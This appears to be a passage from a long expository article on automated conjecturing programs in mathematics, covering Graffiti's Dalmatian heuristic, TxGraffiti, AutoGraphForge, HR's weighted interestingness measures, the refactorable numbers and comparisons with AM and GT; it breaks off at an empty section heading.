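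Whether a bound is informative also depends on the stored graphs. The Petersen graph has ten vertices, each joined to three others, and its independence number is 4. Its order divided by one more than its maximum degree is 2.5, which is closer to 4 than the radius (2), the number of leaves (0) or the diameter bound (2). The program rejected this bound, but would have accepted it if the table had included the Petersen graph.

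### The limit on the number of conjectures

The Dalmatian heuristic keeps the list of conjectures short however long the program runs, whereas Forever had no limit on its list. Larson and Van Cleemput (2015) point out in *Automated Conjecturing I* that there can never be more conjectures than stored objects, because each remaining conjecture must give the single best bound for at least one object. In the example, four graphs allow at most four conjectures.

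The limit does not measure the quality of the conjectures. Around 2000, DeLaVina wrote Graffiti.pc, a new program for personal computers that used the Dalmatian heuristic as its main filter. She ran it for about 70 hours to find lower bounds on the bipartite number. About 60 of its 200 main graphs still had no exact bound, so it never reached the stopping condition, but it accepted only 16 conjectures. One was the elegant bound that the bipartite number is at least twice the radius, which Fajtlowicz had proved in the 1980s.

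Another of the 16 was much odder. For each edge, one counts the vertices next to at least one of its ends, and s is the smallest such count. The conjectured bound is s raised to the power 1 − t, where t is the number of triangles in the graph. In a graph without triangles the power is 1, so the bound is s. With any triangles, the bound is at most 1 and practically worthless, so the exponent in effect limits the conjecture to triangle-free graphs. Few people would have written it that way, but the mathematician Ryan Pepper proved it.

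### Papers, refutations and selection

By DeLaVina's count, Graffiti's conjectures had inspired about eighty papers and parts of five doctoral theses by the early 2000s. AM and Eurisko inspired no comparable body of work. Paul Erdős, Noga Alon, Béla Bollobás and László Lovász were among those who wrote the papers. Two of the conjectures led to especially well-known results. Erdős, Saks and Sós proved that a graph's independence number is at least its radius, and Fan Chung proved that the independence number is at least the average distance between vertices.

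Most of this success can't be credited to the Dalmatian heuristic. DeLaVina notes that most of the papers dealt with conjectures from the 1980s version of Graffiti. Those conjectures had passed the older filters, which let through a great many false and trivial statements in her demonstrations, and Fajtlowicz had also reviewed them.

Fajtlowicz first looked at some of the output, found counterexamples, added them to the table and ran the program again. He usually added one graph at a time, because he thought he could learn more that way. After a few rounds he announced some of the remaining conjectures, beginning with 18 at a conference in 1986. He said he didn't announce more because "I can't estimate their value", and because he didn't want to send people too many true but trivial conjectures.

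DeLaVina repeated this step with the 115 conjectures from her test of sums. She removed those she recognised as known or trivial, sent the remaining 92 to Fajtlowicz, and asked which he would have considered for *Written on the Wall*. He picked five within half an hour. She added two and sent these seven, along with the six from her first demonstration, to a mailing list. Readers soon showed that two of the seven were false.

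Many of the announced conjectures were false too. In the early 1990s, Tony Brewster, Michael Dinneen and Vance Faber tested more than 200 of them on every graph with ten or fewer vertices, and reported new counterexamples and proofs. A false conjecture could still be useful to Fajtlowicz, since its counterexample became a new row in the table.

### Putting known theorems in the program

Larson and Van Cleemput rebuilt the Dalmatian heuristic as free software and applied it to number theory, matrices and game positions as well as graphs. They chose some subjects because they knew little about them, and searched textbooks for invariants. They concluded from the results that a conjecturing program does not need rules specific to its subject. Lenat had written AM's rules for elementary mathematics, and blamed the program's failure on its lack of new rules.

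Their simplest example shows that reaching the stopping condition doesn't make a conjecture plausible. The program looks for lower bounds on the number of primes up to x, with only 5 and 16 as stored examples. Its ninth candidate adds the number of different prime factors of x to the number of its divisors. This gives the correct counts for both examples, 3 and 6, so the program stops. But the bound fails for x = 2, where it gives 3 although there is only one prime up to 2.

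Larson and Van Cleemput also used an idea from the mathematician Barry Mazur. If a user first stores known theorems as accepted bounds, the program can accept a new conjecture only if it gives a tighter bound than all of them for at least one stored object. Any accepted conjecture that is true therefore improves on those theorems.

In their 2017 summary, Larson and Van Cleemput describe a run on the domination number, which is the size of the smallest set of vertices such that every vertex outside it is next to one in it. The run used no stored theorems and ended with four graphs and a single conjecture, that the domination number is at most the matching number, which was already well known. They then removed the matching number from the table and got three conjectures. Two were known, and Pepper disproved the third with a 24-vertex counterexample.

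With his graph in the table, the next run produced 14 conjectures. Stephen Hedetniemi, an expert on domination, found counterexamples to four. He pointed out that a fifth was false for the two smallest graphs and trivially true for all others, and that a sixth followed from a well-known result. The heuristic had kept the list short enough for an expert to go through, but an expert still had to identify the false and trivial conjectures.

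### TxGraffiti

Graffiti built one expression after another and tested each. Randy Davila's TxGraffiti, in use since 2017, instead starts with a target invariant, another invariant f and a class of graphs, and calculates the best straight-line bound directly. For an upper bound on the independence number α, it finds the numbers m and b for which α ≤ m × f + b holds for every stored graph in the class and the total gap between the two sides is as small as possible. This is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve quickly.

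The program originally ranked the results by touch number alone. Davila later added a version of the Dalmatian heuristic that goes through the ranked list once. It keeps the top conjecture and generally keeps a later one only if it is exact for a graph on which none of the conjectures already kept is exact.

In Davila's example with nine graphs, the method produces 18 upper bounds on the independence number. The best is the order minus the minimum degree, which is exact for seven graphs. The next is the order minus the matching number, which is exact for six, including one that the first bound misses. No other bound is exact for the remaining graph, so the filter discards the other 16.

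One discarded bound was that the independence number of a connected regular graph (one whose vertices all have the same degree) is at most the matching number. An earlier version of TxGraffiti had conjectured this for regular graphs, and Yair Caro and colleagues had proved it in 2022. The new filter dropped it because a broader bound was already exact for the same examples. A conjecture can therefore merit a published proof and still be redundant in a particular table.

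Davila also tried bounds that combined several invariants, but found that mathematicians took little interest in them, even when they were tighter. He therefore favoured bounds with a single invariant on the right-hand side.

*In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) lists nine TxGraffiti conjectures that became theorems. It describes human insight as the driving force of the project, because mathematicians tested the conjectures, found counterexamples and shaped the criteria the program used to choose conjectures. It also presents four conjectures, selected from hundreds, that nobody had been able to prove or refute. Other mathematicians settled two of them in 2026.

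### Two conjectures settled in 2026

The older of the two dates from 2016 and gives a lower bound on the independence number. It combines the residue with the annihilation number, which one finds by adding up the degrees from the smallest upwards for as long as the total does not exceed the number of edges. The annihilation number is how many degrees fit. The conjecture is that for every connected graph with more than one vertex, the independence number is at least

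> (annihilation number + residue) ÷ maximum degree

For the path P₅, this gives (3 + 2) ÷ 2, or 2.5.

Gupta (2026) proved in *An annihilation-number Caro-Wei bound* that the inequality holds for every connected graph with at least three vertices. It fails for the single edge, where the formula gives 2 but the independence number is 1. Kadrawi and Levit (2026) independently proved the inequality in *Annihilation, Independence, and Residue*.

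Gupta also showed that the bound is nearly useless, because it can improve on the residue alone only for paths and cycles, whose independence numbers are easy to work out anyway. If any vertex has degree three or more, the formula never gives a higher value than the residue. For the star K₁,₄, it gives 2, while the residue gives the exact independence number, 4.

TxGraffiti had selected this conjecture by touch number, before it had a Dalmatian filter. Gupta showed that the two sides are equal for exactly eight connected graphs with three or more vertices, and none of the eight has more than seven vertices. The touch number was misleading because the program's table was full of small, familiar graphs, which made the bound look much tighter than it is. If the program had stored the residue as a known bound and applied Fajtlowicz's test, only paths and cycles could have counted in favour of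 the new bound.

The second conjecture, from 2017, concerns zero forcing, a process that starts with some vertices coloured blue. Whenever a blue vertex has exactly one neighbour that isn't blue, that neighbour turns blue. The zero forcing number is the smallest number of starting blue vertices that can turn the whole graph blue. TxGraffiti's conjecture is that for every connected graph with maximum degree at most three, except K₄, this number is at most the independence number plus one.

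Mathematicians proved several special cases of the conjecture. Fischer (2026) then disproved it in *A counterexample to the zero forcing versus independence conjecture* with a graph that has 24 vertices, an independence number of 9 and a zero forcing number of 11. A second graph, with 36 vertices, shows that the conjecture also fails when every vertex has degree exactly three. Fischer found both graphs with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 5 and checked them with a short program that anyone can run. An exhaustive search through small graphs would not have reached either one, and the collection that Brewster and colleagues used stopped at ten vertices.

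People are also still working on the older programs' conjectures. *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves numbers 141 to 143 on DeLaVina's list. *SCALAR* (2026) takes the method outside mathematics, applying TxGraffiti and its filters to a table of quantum circuits.

### Thousands of conjectures again

The most ambitious descendant of Graffiti so far, described in *AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026), has brought back the problem that the Dalmatian heuristic was meant to solve. The system makes conjectures with TxGraffiti's latest engine, searches for counterexamples, adds any it finds to the table and starts again. It applies the Dalmatian heuristic, ranks conjectures by touch number, and has a filter called Morgan that does the same job as echo.

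AutoGraphForge also has a much stronger test for redundancy than irin or cncl. It stores 559 known relations between invariants and uses linear optimisation to check whether some weighted combination of them implies a new inequality. For example, a graph's vertex connectivity is at most its edge connectivity, which is at most its minimum degree, so the test rejects as redundant the claim that vertex connectivity is at most the average of the other two.

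The system looks for counterexamples by testing each conjecture on 348,207 graphs, including every connected graph with two to nine vertices, and then trying several search algorithms. In a preliminary round, it refuted 1,249 of 3,959 candidates. The main run started with 2,860 graphs in the table and continued until no new counterexamples appeared. After merging the results and removing duplicates, Pastorek had 6,522 conjectures.

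This doesn't contradict Larson and Van Cleemput's limit, which applies to bounds on one target for one class of graphs. AutoGraphForge had 45 targets and many classes, so the total number of conjectures could be large even if the Dalmatian heuristic kept each list short. AutoGraphForge also produced 3,845 statements of another kind, that graphs with certain properties must have some further property.

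Pastorek examined the 100 conjectures with the highest touch numbers. Of these, 49 were known results, two followed from stronger conjectures on the list, and one included a condition that made no difference. He did not know the other 48 to be trivial or false. He proved some of the program's conjectures by hand, including relations between the annihilation number and the smallest number of edges that touch every vertex. But he found that much of what he checked was true trivially or by the program's definitions. For example, one conjecture was that any graph whose radius is at most a given number is connected, which is true because the program defines the radius only for connected graphs.

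## How did HR turn interestingness into a weighted sum?

Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh named HR after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. The program invented its own concepts, which Graffiti had left to its users, and scored them with a handful of formulas. Most of AM's rules for assessing concepts based a concept's interest on the interest of something else, but each of HR's formulas calculated a number between 0 and 1 from the program's own data. The user chose a weight for each number, and HR added up the weighted numbers and built new concepts from the existing ones with the highest totals.

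### Concepts as tables of data

HR stored each concept as a table. In the table for "divisor", each row holds a number and one of its divisors, so the rows for 6 are (6, 1), (6, 2), (6, 3) and (6, 6). This table has 27 rows for the numbers from 1 to 10. The table for "prime number" has one column, listing the primes.

Production rules turn one or two old tables into a new one. Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000), in *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences*, describe seven general rules and three more that rely on the natural order of the numbers:

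| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Counts the entries for each object | From the divisors of n to τ(n), the number of divisors |
| Split | Keeps the rows with a chosen value | From τ(n) to the numbers with τ(n) = 2, which are the primes |
| Match | Keeps the rows in which two columns agree | From n = a × b to n = a × a |
| Exists | Keeps the objects that have at least one entry | From n = a × a to the square numbers |
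| Forall | Keeps the objects for which a relation always holds | From "neighbouring vertices" to graphs in which all vertices are neighbours |
| Negate | Keeps whatever the old table leaves out | From even numbers to odd numbers |
| Compose | Combines two tables | From τ(n) and "divisor" to the cases where τ(n) divides n |
| Record | Keeps the numbers that give a function a new highest value | From τ(n) to the highly composite numbers |
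| Difference | Subtracts each term of a sequence from the next | From 1, 4, 9, 16 to 3, 5, 7 |
| Extreme | Keeps the largest or smallest entry | From prime divisors to the greatest prime divisor |

HR also records the steps that led to each table and can write out a definition from them. It reaches the primes by applying two rules, size and then split. None of the rules mentions primes, but Colton and colleagues derived the rules by studying the kinds of concept mathematicians define, so they tend to produce familiar constructions from the start.

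### The five measures

The measures grew out of work on groups. A finite group is a finite set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and satisfies three axioms. Two of these require an identity, which leaves every other element unchanged, and an inverse for each element, which combines with it to give the identity. Group theorists put great effort into classifying groups, and Colton, Cresswell and Bundy (1997) proposed in *The Use of Classification in Automated Mathematical Concept Formation* to value a concept by how much it helps with classification.

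Two of HR's measures, parsimony and acuity, treated a concept as a way of describing each group. Parsimony measured how short the descriptions were, as the average over all the groups of one divided by the length of the description. For example, the centre of a group is the set of elements that give the same result on either side of every other element. In four sample groups, the centres had 3, 4, 6 and 1 elements, so parsimony was the average of 1/3, 1/4, 1/6 and 1, or 7/16. Acuity measured how distinctive the descriptions were, as the number of different descriptions minus one, divided by the number of groups minus one.

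In the later program, two objects fall into the same category if a concept's table describes them in the same way. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *Automated Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, give τ(n) as an example. It takes the values 1, 2, 2 and 3 for the first four numbers, so it sorts them into [1], [2, 3] and [4]. The five measures that Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, define are:

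| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Parsimony | Inversely proportional to the size of the concept's table |
| Complexity | Inversely proportional to the number of production rule steps used to build the concept |
| Novelty | Inversely proportional to the number of other concepts that give the same categorisation |
| Invariance | Of the pairs of objects that belong together in a target categorisation, the proportion that the concept puts together |
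| Discrimination | Of the pairs that belong apart in the target, the proportion that the concept separates |

Despite its name, the complexity measure gives high scores to simple concepts. Invariance and discrimination apply only if the user sets a target. HR scales each measure so that 0 is the worst score and 1 the best, then calculates:

> Score = w₁ × parsimony + w₂ × complexity + w₃ × novelty + w₄ × invariance + w₅ × discrimination

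The user chooses the weights w₁ to w₅ before the run. HR usually re-sorts its concepts after every ten new ones. It can also rank its production rules by the average score of the concepts each has produced. A later version used eight measures.

Measures with the same name can differ between papers. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), which tries to learn replacements for HR's measures, defines parsimony as having few inputs, so its results for parsimony concern a different quantity from HR's.

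### Can the measures tell primes from refactorable numbers?

A number is refactorable if it is divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 8 has four divisors, and 4 divides 8. The refactorable numbers up to 10 are 1, 2, 8 and 9. The primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. HR can build the refactorables with three rules: *size* produces τ(n), the number of divisors of n, *compose* keeps the cases where τ(n) divides n, and *exists* drops the column for τ(n).

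The two concepts have the same parsimony because both tables have four rows. The 1997 formulas also give them equal scores. For these ten numbers, every description is a single "yes" or "no", so both concepts get a perfect parsimony of 1. There are only two different descriptions, so both get an acuity of (2 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1), or 1/9. Colton and colleagues had warned that all yes-or-no concepts would do badly on acuity.

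The complexity measure does separate them, favouring the primes because they take two steps instead of three. But "numbers with exactly four divisors" also takes two steps, so the primes' advantage has nothing to do with their role in arithmetic. Parsimony, which favours smaller tables, ranks the primes last among the concepts defined by an exact number of divisors. Up to 10, there are four primes, but only one number with exactly one divisor, two with three and three with four.

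Novelty depends on what else HR has built. The primes and the refactorables sort the ten numbers differently, so each starts with its own categorisation. If HR then applies negate to the primes, it gets the non-primes, which sort the numbers into the same two groups, and the primes lose novelty. The refactorables lose novelty in the same way when HR negates them, so whichever concept HR negates first has the lower novelty until HR negates the other.

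Even the tie on parsimony depends on stopping at 10. In one run, Colton and colleagues used the numbers from 1 to 17, which include seven primes but only five refactorables, so the refactorables score higher on parsimony.

### Changing the weights

The weights can reorder a list of concepts almost completely. The example below assumes the simplest scaling, in which each measure is one divided by the relevant count. The count for novelty includes the concept itself to avoid dividing by zero. Besides the five concepts shown, HR has built the non-primes, the non-squares and the intermediate steps.

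| Concept | Rows | Steps | Concepts with the same categorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ(n) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers with three divisors (4, 9) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Squares (1, 4, 9) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Refactorables (1, 2, 8, 9) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Primes (2, 3, 5, 7) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the user gives one measure 80% of the weight and the other two 10% each. The scores are then:

| Concept | Mostly parsimony | Mostly complexity | Mostly novelty |
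|---|---|---|---|
| τ(n) | 0.280 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Numbers with three divisors | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.900 |
| Squares | 0.367 | 0.483 | 0.483 |
| Refactorables | 0.333 | 0.392 | 0.858 |
| Primes | 0.300 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

τ(n) comes last when parsimony dominates and first otherwise. A user who cared mainly about small tables would therefore discourage HR from developing the concept that leads to the primes. The refactorables beat the primes in two columns out of three. If HR now builds the non-refactorables, the refactorables' score in the last column drops from 0.858 to 0.458, just below the primes, although nobody has learned anything new about either concept.

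The primes rank no higher than fourth under any of the three sets of weights. Colton and colleagues expected users to choose weights for the kind of theory they wanted, and did not claim that one setting was correct. A user who wanted many different categorisations, for example, would give novelty a heavy weight.

### Setting a target

A user who knows what a concept should do can avoid much of this by giving HR a target categorisation, which Colton and colleagues call a "gold standard". Suppose the target splits the numbers 1 to 4 into squares, [1, 4], and non-squares, [2, 3]. τ(n) splits them into [1], [2, 3] and [4]. It keeps together one of the two pairs that the target groups, so its invariance is 1/2, and it separates all four pairs that the target separates, so its discrimination is 1. HR needs both measures because a concept that described every number differently would have perfect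 discrimination but zero invariance.

HR can distinguish the primes from the refactorables when it has a target classification. If the target is to sort the numbers from 1 to 10 into primes and non-primes, 21 pairs of numbers belong in the same group and 24 belong in different groups.

| Concept | Invariance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 21/21 | 24/24 |
| τ(n) | 10/21 | 24/24 |
| Refactorables | 9/21 | 12/24 |

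With equal weights on the two measures, τ(n) scores 0.74 and the refactorables 0.46. HR would therefore develop τ(n) first, and the primes are one step further. But the user had to know which numbers were prime to write the target. Novelty also conflicts with having a target, since it rewards unfamiliar categorisations while the other two measures reward a particular one, so users often set one or more weights to zero.

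Targets suit problems in which people know the right grouping but not a convenient way to calculate it. Colton and colleagues asked HR for a function that distinguishes all the groups with up to six elements, counting groups with the same structure as one. HR produced a function that counts the triples (a, b, c) for which a * b = c and b * c = a. Its values for the eight groups are 1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 18, which are all different. Colton and colleagues had not expected such a simple function to work. In *Automatic Identification of Mathematical Concepts* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000), they also used HR to find definitions for given integer sequences and continue them.

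### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

Without a target, HR had another source of evidence, the theorems in which a concept appeared. Whenever HR made a new table, it checked whether an old concept had the same one. If so, it conjectured that the two definitions were equivalent. Early in a run on group theory, it built the concept of elements a for which a * a = a. In every group it had stored, the only such element was the identity, so HR conjectured:

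> a * a = a exactly when a is the identity.

HR split this into two implications and passed each to Otter, William McCune's theorem prover, usually with a ten-second limit. Both are easy to prove. The identity combined with itself is the identity, and if a * a = a, combining both sides with the inverse of a shows that a is the identity.

If Otter failed to prove a conjecture, HR used MACE, another of McCune's programs, to search for a small finite counterexample. MACE spent ten seconds looking for one with one element, ten more looking for one with two, and so on. Because MACE could supply examples, HR could start from the axioms alone. The first example was the group with one element, and with so little data HR made many false conjectures, such as that a * b always equals b * a. MACE refuted this one with the smallest group for which it fails, which has six elements. As with Graffiti, the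 counterexample was added to the data, and HR then recalculated all its tables.

HR then used the conjectures to rescore the concepts in them. It rated a theorem by combining its difficulty, based on the length of Otter's proof, with its surprisingness. Surprisingness was the number of concepts used to construct one of the theorem's two definitions but not the other. A concept's rating rose or fell with the average rating of its conjectures.

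The 2000 survey by Colton and colleagues instead describes surprisingness as a proportion of the concepts involved. In the identity example, one side comes from the group operation and the other is a starting concept, so the two share almost no construction history. The theorem should therefore be one of the most surprising possible when measured as a proportion, but it scores low as a count because so few concepts are involved.

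If neither Otter nor MACE could settle a conjecture in the time allowed, HR gave it a difficulty of zero, which lowered the ratings of the concepts in it. Colton and colleagues acknowledged that these were probably the hardest and most interesting conjectures, but called the rule "counter-intuitive, but sensible" as long as HR had so few ways to settle them. HR therefore favoured concepts whose theorems were hard for Otter but could still be proved within the time limit.

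### Did the score improve the search?

Colton and colleagues tested the whole cycle by running HR for two hours at a time on groups and two other algebras. They compared best-first search with choosing each step at random and with exhaustive search. In the weighted sum, a concept's novelty counted for a quarter and the ratings of its theorems for the rest, with difficulty and surprisingness weighted equally.

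| Algebra | Search | Theorems | Average proof length | Average surprisingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Best-first | 495 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| | Exhaustive | 665 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| | Random | 465 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Quasigroups | Best-first | 192 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| | Exhaustive | 184 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| | Random | 232 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Robbins algebras | Best-first | 173 | 28.1 | 1.2 |
| | Exhaustive | 136 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
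| | Random | 70 | 14.8 | 1.5 |

Best-first search led to the longest proofs in all three algebras, by a wide margin in one. The authors concluded that the heuristic improved the quality of the theory as measured by difficulty. Proof length was part of the score, so this shows that the score could steer HR towards what it rewarded, but not that the theorems were better in any other sense. There was also only one run of each kind.

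Surprisingness was also part of the score, and random search scored best on it every time. The paper attributes this to best-first search concentrating on a few concepts, while random search explores a wider range and so finds more varied conjectures.

HR found some worthwhile theorems, for instance that if every element of a group combined with itself gives the identity, then a * b always equals b * a. But the feedback from proofs could not help HR choose between primes and refactorables. Otter dealt poorly with the numbers that the size and split rules introduce, so the authors left both rules out of these runs, and HR cannot count divisors without size. When they used HR to invent number sequences, they switched off this way of making and proving conjectures.

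### Sequences for the encyclopedia

In number theory, the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences was used to help judge HR's output. Neil Sloane had been collecting the sequences for 35 years, and the encyclopedia held about 54,000 of them in 2000. He accepted only sequences that were infinite, well-defined and interesting.

In a ten-minute run that started with integers, divisors and multiplication, HR produced 233 sequences. The encyclopedia already contained 51 of them, including 14 of its 120 "core" sequences. Colton and colleagues judged 45 of the other 182 unsuitable because they were finite or too specialised, and considered the remaining 137 worth investigating.

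HR found 40 of the 51 known sequences in the first minute, when its concepts were still simple. HR's developers concluded that several shallow searches from different starting concepts might be better than one deep search. The early finds also suggest that the weighted sum mattered less here than the production rules and the cap on complexity, since an exhaustive search would probably have reached most of the simple concepts too.

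To investigate a new sequence, HR searched the encyclopedia for sequences that contained it, lay inside it or never overlapped with it. HR found 3,605 sequences that seemed to lie inside "numbers with a square number of divisors". Requiring at least three shared terms cut these to 390. Keeping only sequences with the keyword "nice", which people had already given to sequences they found appealing, cut the original 3,605 to 34.

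By 2000 the encyclopedia had accepted all 17 of the HR sequences that the authors had submitted. They had sent only those for which HR had also found an interesting conjecture. Not all of the sequences look important to mathematics. For example, *A036433*, which the OEIS credits HR with inventing, lists numbers whose number of divisors is one of their digits, a property that depends on writing them in base ten.

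HR's best results connected the new sequences with known ones:

- **Prime sums of divisors.** HR conjectured that if the divisors of a number add up to a prime, the number of divisors is also prime. The divisors of 16 add up to 31, for example, and there are five of them. Colton and colleagues proved the conjecture and called it perhaps their most aesthetic result.
- **Squares of highly composite numbers.** HR counted the ways to write n as a × b where a divides b. It then listed the numbers that set a new record, which begin 1, 4, 16, 36, and conjectured that they are all squares. The authors proved that they are exactly the squares of the highly composite numbers, which AM had also found.

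### How interesting are the refactorable numbers?

The refactorables were the first of HR's sequences that the authors submitted, and the weighted sum did not pick them out. Colton noticed that the sequence mixed odd and even numbers, had plenty of terms below 100 and showed no obvious pattern. He looked it up, found that the encyclopedia didn't have it, and only then checked how HR had defined it.

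HR conjectured that refactorable numbers leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8, and that no perfect number is refactorable. Colton proved both, and also proved that every odd refactorable number is a square. If n is odd, so are all its divisors, including τ(n), the number of divisors. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to n, so their number is odd only if one is paired with itself, which makes n a square.

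Another of HR's conjectures amounted to the claim that no refactorable square is divisible by τ(n) − 1. The first exception is 36,360,900, but HR had factorised numbers only up to 100. Colton himself conjectured that three consecutive numbers are never all refactorable, having ruled out any example below 10⁵³. Zelinsky proved the conjecture in 2002, according to MathWorld's *Refactorable Number*.

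The authors at first believed that HR had invented the concept. In March 1999 Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper told Colton that they had defined the same numbers in 1990 as "tau numbers" and had proved that they become vanishingly rare among large numbers. Colton replied that the news undermined only his claim of novelty, and that the concept's recent human origin was further evidence that HR could find interesting ideas. He also admitted to some luck, since he might never have studied the sequence if the encyclopedia had already listed it.

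Other people took up refactorable numbers, and by 2000 various contributors had added more than 30 related sequences to the encyclopedia. But in an online discussion about 15 years later, a mathematician who had written a paper on these numbers described them as recreational mathematics, natural and enjoyable but unlikely to lead to deep insights. Published papers on them proved little, because the bar for such work was very low.

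A second mathematician in the discussion could find nothing that the concept of refactorable numbers had made easier to prove or understand in the 25 years since 1990. This critic suggested taking ten simple properties of numbers and joining them in pairs with relations such as "equals" or "divides", and guessed that at least a tenth of the results would be about as new and interesting as the refactorables were when HR found them.

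A defender of HR pointed to the theorem that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, the number of divisors is also prime. The second mathematician had proved it in two minutes, without using refactorable numbers. If the sum is prime, the number must be a power of a single prime p, and the sum is 1 + p + p² and so on, with one term for each divisor. If the number of terms is not prime, the sum factorises. With four terms, for example, it is (1 + p)(1 + p²).

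The critic accepted in principle that the concept might prove useful much later, but would not bet on it. When asked for a concept that people had dismissed as boring and then found useful a decade or more later, the critic couldn't name one offhand.

The objection is fair as a judgement of depth, though 25 years without a use can't settle the matter. It also concerns a concept's consequences, which HR never measured. Parsimony describes a concept's table, complexity its construction, and novelty its resemblance to other concepts. The refactorable numbers score respectably on all three. The closest HR came to measuring consequences was its rating of theorems, which did not apply to these numbers.

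### Later versions

Steel, Colton and colleagues later extended HR in *Cross-domain Mathematical Concept Formation* to concepts that link two subjects, such as groups with a prime number of elements. A second version, HR2, helped reformulate constraint problems, in which a computer must find values that satisfy a list of conditions. It also helped produce new theorems that classify algebras.

Colton, Ramezani and Llano admit in *The HR3 Discovery System* that most of the second version's processing was "to no avail", because it wrote definitions that nobody read and called on other programs to settle conjectures that interested nobody. They designed HR3 to do as little as possible while forming a theory, and to write out definitions and conjectures only when a user asked for them.

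In a test on a small set of facts about animals, HR2 performed 100,000 steps in 151 seconds and produced 3,540 concepts. HR3 performed more than 75 million steps in about 18 seconds and ended with 16,392 concepts. HR3 could also rebuild its concepts on random data to help discard uninteresting conjectures.

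## Do the programs' measures agree with mathematicians?

HR's measures gave the refactorable numbers respectable scores, but at least two mathematicians doubted that the numbers were important. This one case can't settle whether such measures agree with mathematicians in general. Colton and colleagues compared five programs (AM, Graffiti, HR, GT and a geometry system) and drew six notions of interestingness from them.

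### GT and the geometry system

Susan Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College in New York, wrote GT (the Graph Theorist) to invent properties of graphs and prove theorems about them. GT defined each property by a recipe for building every graph that has it (Epstein 1988, *Learning and discovery*). The recipe for acyclic graphs, which contain no cycles, starts with one vertex and repeatedly adds either a separate vertex or a vertex joined to an existing one. The recipe for trees also starts with one vertex, but it must join every new vertex to an existing one. Each step in building a tree is therefore also an allowed step in building an acyclic graph, which proves that every tree is acyclic.

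GT rated the tasks on its agenda but did not assign worth values to its concepts. It looked for links between the properties it already had before inventing new ones. It rejected a new definition as uninteresting if the definition produced very few graphs, or if it was meant to generalise an earlier one but covered only graphs that the earlier one was already known to cover. Starting with only the definition of a graph, GT found acyclic, connected and bipartite graphs, trees and stars in about three and a half minutes.

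Rajiv Bagai and colleagues published a system for plane geometry in 1993 that used no examples. According to Colton and colleagues, it described diagrams by listing points, lines and relations such as "parallel". Each time it added a relation, it conjectured that the resulting diagram was impossible to draw, and a theorem prover checked the conjecture. For example, if the system took a parallelogram and added the condition that its diagonals are parallel, the prover would show that no such diagram exists. The system would then record the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram are never parallel, discard the diagram, and keep building from diagrams that had not been proved impossible.

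### Six notions of interestingness

The six notions are:

- Plausibility: a conjecture should fit the examples that the program has.
- Novelty: a concept or conjecture should not repeat an earlier one or follow easily from it.
- Surprisingness: it should not be obvious from the way the program constructed it.
- Applicability: this is the share of the stored objects that a concept or conjecture covers.
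- Comprehensibility: a reader should be able to understand it, which usually means that it is simple.
- Utility: it should help with a task or a topic that the user has chosen.

| Notion | AM | GT | Graffiti | Bagai's system | HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Tests a conjecture on examples and may repair it if it fails | Tests it on examples, then tries to prove it | Tests it on all stored graphs | Goes straight to a proof | Finds it in the stored data, then tries to prove it |
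| Novelty | Favours recent concepts and those reached by several routes | Links equivalent properties | Requires a new bound to improve on earlier ones | Skips diagrams that differ only in their labels | Favours unusual categorisations |
| Surprisingness | Favours a concept with a property its parents lack | Skips conjectures that are true by construction | Deletes inequalities between closely related invariants | None | Favours equivalences between differently constructed concepts |
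| Applicability | Marks down concepts with few examples | Discards concepts with few examples | Deletes a conjecture about a special class if it holds more widely | Looks for diagrams with no examples | Favours small tables |
| Comprehensibility | Lets the user name concepts | Builds simpler concepts first | States everything as an inequality | Builds simpler diagrams first | Favours concepts built in few steps |
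| Utility | Develops concepts the user names | Concentrates on a concept the user picks | Concentrates on a class of graphs the user picks | None | Compares concepts with a target categorisation |

Measures with the same name can differ greatly. GT and Graffiti used surprisingness only to remove statements that were too obvious, while HR also used it to raise the scores of concepts. HR's designers prevented some obvious statements by forbidding certain constructions. For example, HR could not apply *negate* twice in a row, because "not not prime" means "prime".

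### Are few examples good or bad?

The programs differed most in how they treated applicability. If a new concept had few examples, AM and GT first searched for more. If that failed, AM lowered the concept's score and GT discarded it. HR's parsimony measure instead gave higher scores to concepts with smaller tables. It therefore scored the numbers with three divisors above the primes, which are more numerous. AM's rule would have been more likely to lower the score of the numbers with three divisors.

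Each preference makes sense for the program that used it. AM got its conjectures from examples, so it had little basis for conjectures about a concept with very few of them. HR treated a concept as a way of describing objects, and favoured short descriptions. Favouring small tables also led HR towards more specialised concepts, which Colton and colleagues say could help to control its search.

AM itself counted rarity in a concept's favor as well as against it, since it gave credit to a concept whose examples all satisfied a rarely satisfied predicate. When AM or GT found no examples of a concept, it conjectured that there were none. One of AM's rules rated such conjectures as interesting, and Bagai's system produced only conjectures of this kind.

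Novelty can also count for or against a concept. AM and HR gave credit to a concept with two different definitions, but when two different concepts sorted the objects into the same groups, HR lowered the novelty of both. Colton and colleagues conclude more generally that one must keep a measure separate from how a program uses it.

Mathematicians can't agree or disagree with applicability itself, because it is only a proportion. It also depends on what the program has stored. For example, squares make up 30% of the numbers up to 10 but only 10% of the numbers up to 100. Mathematicians can only share or reject a particular program's preference for high or low values. AM and HR have conflicting preferences when a concept has few examples, so they can't both be right about the same concept.

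### Immediate and evolving measures

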